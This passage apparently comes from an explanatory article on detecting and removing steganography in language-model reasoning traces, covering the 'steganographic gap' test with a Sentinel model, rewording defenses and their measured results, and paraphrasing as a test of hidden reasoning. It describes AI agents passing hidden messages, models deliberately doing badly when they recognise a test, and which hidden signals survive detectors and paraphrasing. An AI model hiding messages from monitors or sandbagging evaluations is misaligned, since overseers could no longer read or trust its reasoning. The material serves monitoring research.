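The size of the gap depends on someone choosing the right task. Anwar and colleagues took solutions to math and science problems and encoded the words but left the numbers readable. When the task was to give the answer, the gap stayed below about 0.15 even with every word encoded, because the Sentinel could work from the numbers. The gap rose sharply when the task was to say whether the trace mentioned being tested. A developer who had tried only the first task would have concluded that the traces contained very little hidden information.

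Testing more tasks helps, but it can't rule out hidden messages. The researchers prove that for any finite list of tasks, some message exists that produces no gap on any of them. The test also misses messages that become useful only later, or only when combined with information the test doesn't include. It has similar trouble with backdoor triggers. A watermark also produces no gap, which is the correct result if the watermark only identifies the text's origin and is unrelated to the task.

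The choice of Sentinel is just as important, because a Sentinel that is worse than the receiver at understanding ordinary text can produce a gap without any hidden message. In another experiment with loan summaries, the Sentinel got only 48 percent of decisions right, apparently because it was unfamiliar with their style. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65 percent and the gap fell from 52 to about 35 points.

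A more capable model isn't always a better Sentinel. When the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to reason in code, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than ones based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may be similar in ways that help them decode each other's text, or that the newer models' safety restrictions interfered. They recommend trying several Sentinels, because a gap that remains with every capable Sentinel is better evidence of a hidden message.

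For the test to work, researchers must also be able to replay the text to both readers and observe their responses safely. This is usually possible with reasoning traces. But a model that recognizes the test could deliberately do badly on it, which would make the gap look smaller.

### Rewording as a defense

Like the wartime censor, a developer can have every text reworded before the receiver sees it, in this case by a second model. This can destroy a hidden message that depends on the choice of words, even if nobody knows the message exists.

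Rewording works less well against hidden messages when a detector chooses which texts to reword. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a rewriting program on 104 texts with messages hidden in their choice of synonyms. Rewriting every text prevented complete recovery of 103 of the messages. Rewriting only the texts flagged by a detector set to avoid false alarms prevented complete recovery of just one. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 texts that contained no message. This fits the prisoners' example, because a single text may give a detector very little evidence.

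Rewriting every text avoids that problem, but parts of a message may survive. In a newer study, *Despite Instructions* (2026), leading AI agents did pass hidden messages, and rewording reduced correct recovery from 98.8 to 45 percent.

Anwar and colleagues tested how rewording affects six kinds of hidden signal in loan summaries. Each signal revealed the applicant's nationality, and a receiver that could read it made every loan decision correctly. The researchers told a model either to reword the summaries while keeping all the details or, more strongly, to disrupt any possible hidden signal while preserving the meaning. The table shows the receiver's accuracy after rewording. Guessing would give 50 percent.

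| Location of the signal | No rewording | Light rewording | Heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (two signals) | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Words or sentence structure (two signals) | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Content (two signals) | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Neither version did much to remove signals in the content, such as a favorable or unfavorable interpretation of the same job history. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the content, so it keeps the signal too.

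Heavy rewording, used here as a defense, also introduced errors that changed the meaning of some summaries. The model rated 97 percent of the lightly reworded summaries as keeping their meaning, but only 84 percent of the heavily reworded ones. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. In others, "12 years" became "a decade and a half", and "full-time" became "permanent".

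The 84 percent is uncertain because the same model both reworded the summaries and judged the results. The researchers also measured the effect of rewording on loan decisions, using 2,000 ordinary summaries with no hidden signal. Heavy rewording lowered the Sentinel's overall accuracy from 69 to 66 percent. The Sentinel correctly rejected 59 percent of bad applications, down from 67, and correctly accepted 74 percent of good ones, up from 71. The rewording had often blurred or dropped details that counted against the applicant, such as high expenses.

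Rewording a text does not remove its false statements. "Norwood has not sued Calvex" might become "Calvex faces no lawsuit from Norwood", which is just as false. Rewording can also introduce errors, and an embedding-based similarity check may miss them, just as it can miss an added "not". A developer who rewords texts should therefore keep the originals to check the new versions against, and because a monitor may need the exact words.

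### Rewording as a test

Researchers have also used rewording to test whether a model relies on hidden reasoning. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Fabien Roger of Anthropic took 10,000 correct solutions to math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a model paraphrase the reasoning. He then trained one copy of a base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the first copy should have done clearly better. The two did about equally well, which suggests that hidden reasoning did not play a significant role.

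Anwar and colleagues object that either result of such a test is ambiguous. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no hidden reasoning, or it may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphrasing may have removed hidden reasoning or damaged ordinary reasoning. Their loan experiments show that paraphrasing can fail in both ways. But they planted the hidden signals in those experiments themselves, and a math solution probably offers fewer ways to hide information in the content than a loan summary does. The objection weakens Roger's conclusion but doesn't refute it.

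A paraphraser can also make hidden reasoning readable instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained one on the coin-flip traces, rewarding it for reducing the steganographic gap and penalizing it if the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the traces more useful to the Sentinel, while the receiver could still use them. For monitoring, this would be more useful than a paraphrase that only removes the code, because it would reveal what the model had been hiding. The training worked on one simple task with known answers and a Sentinel to measure progress. A developer who doesn't know what a model might be hiding would lack a clear task to train on and an easy way to tell whether the paraphrase had revealed everything.
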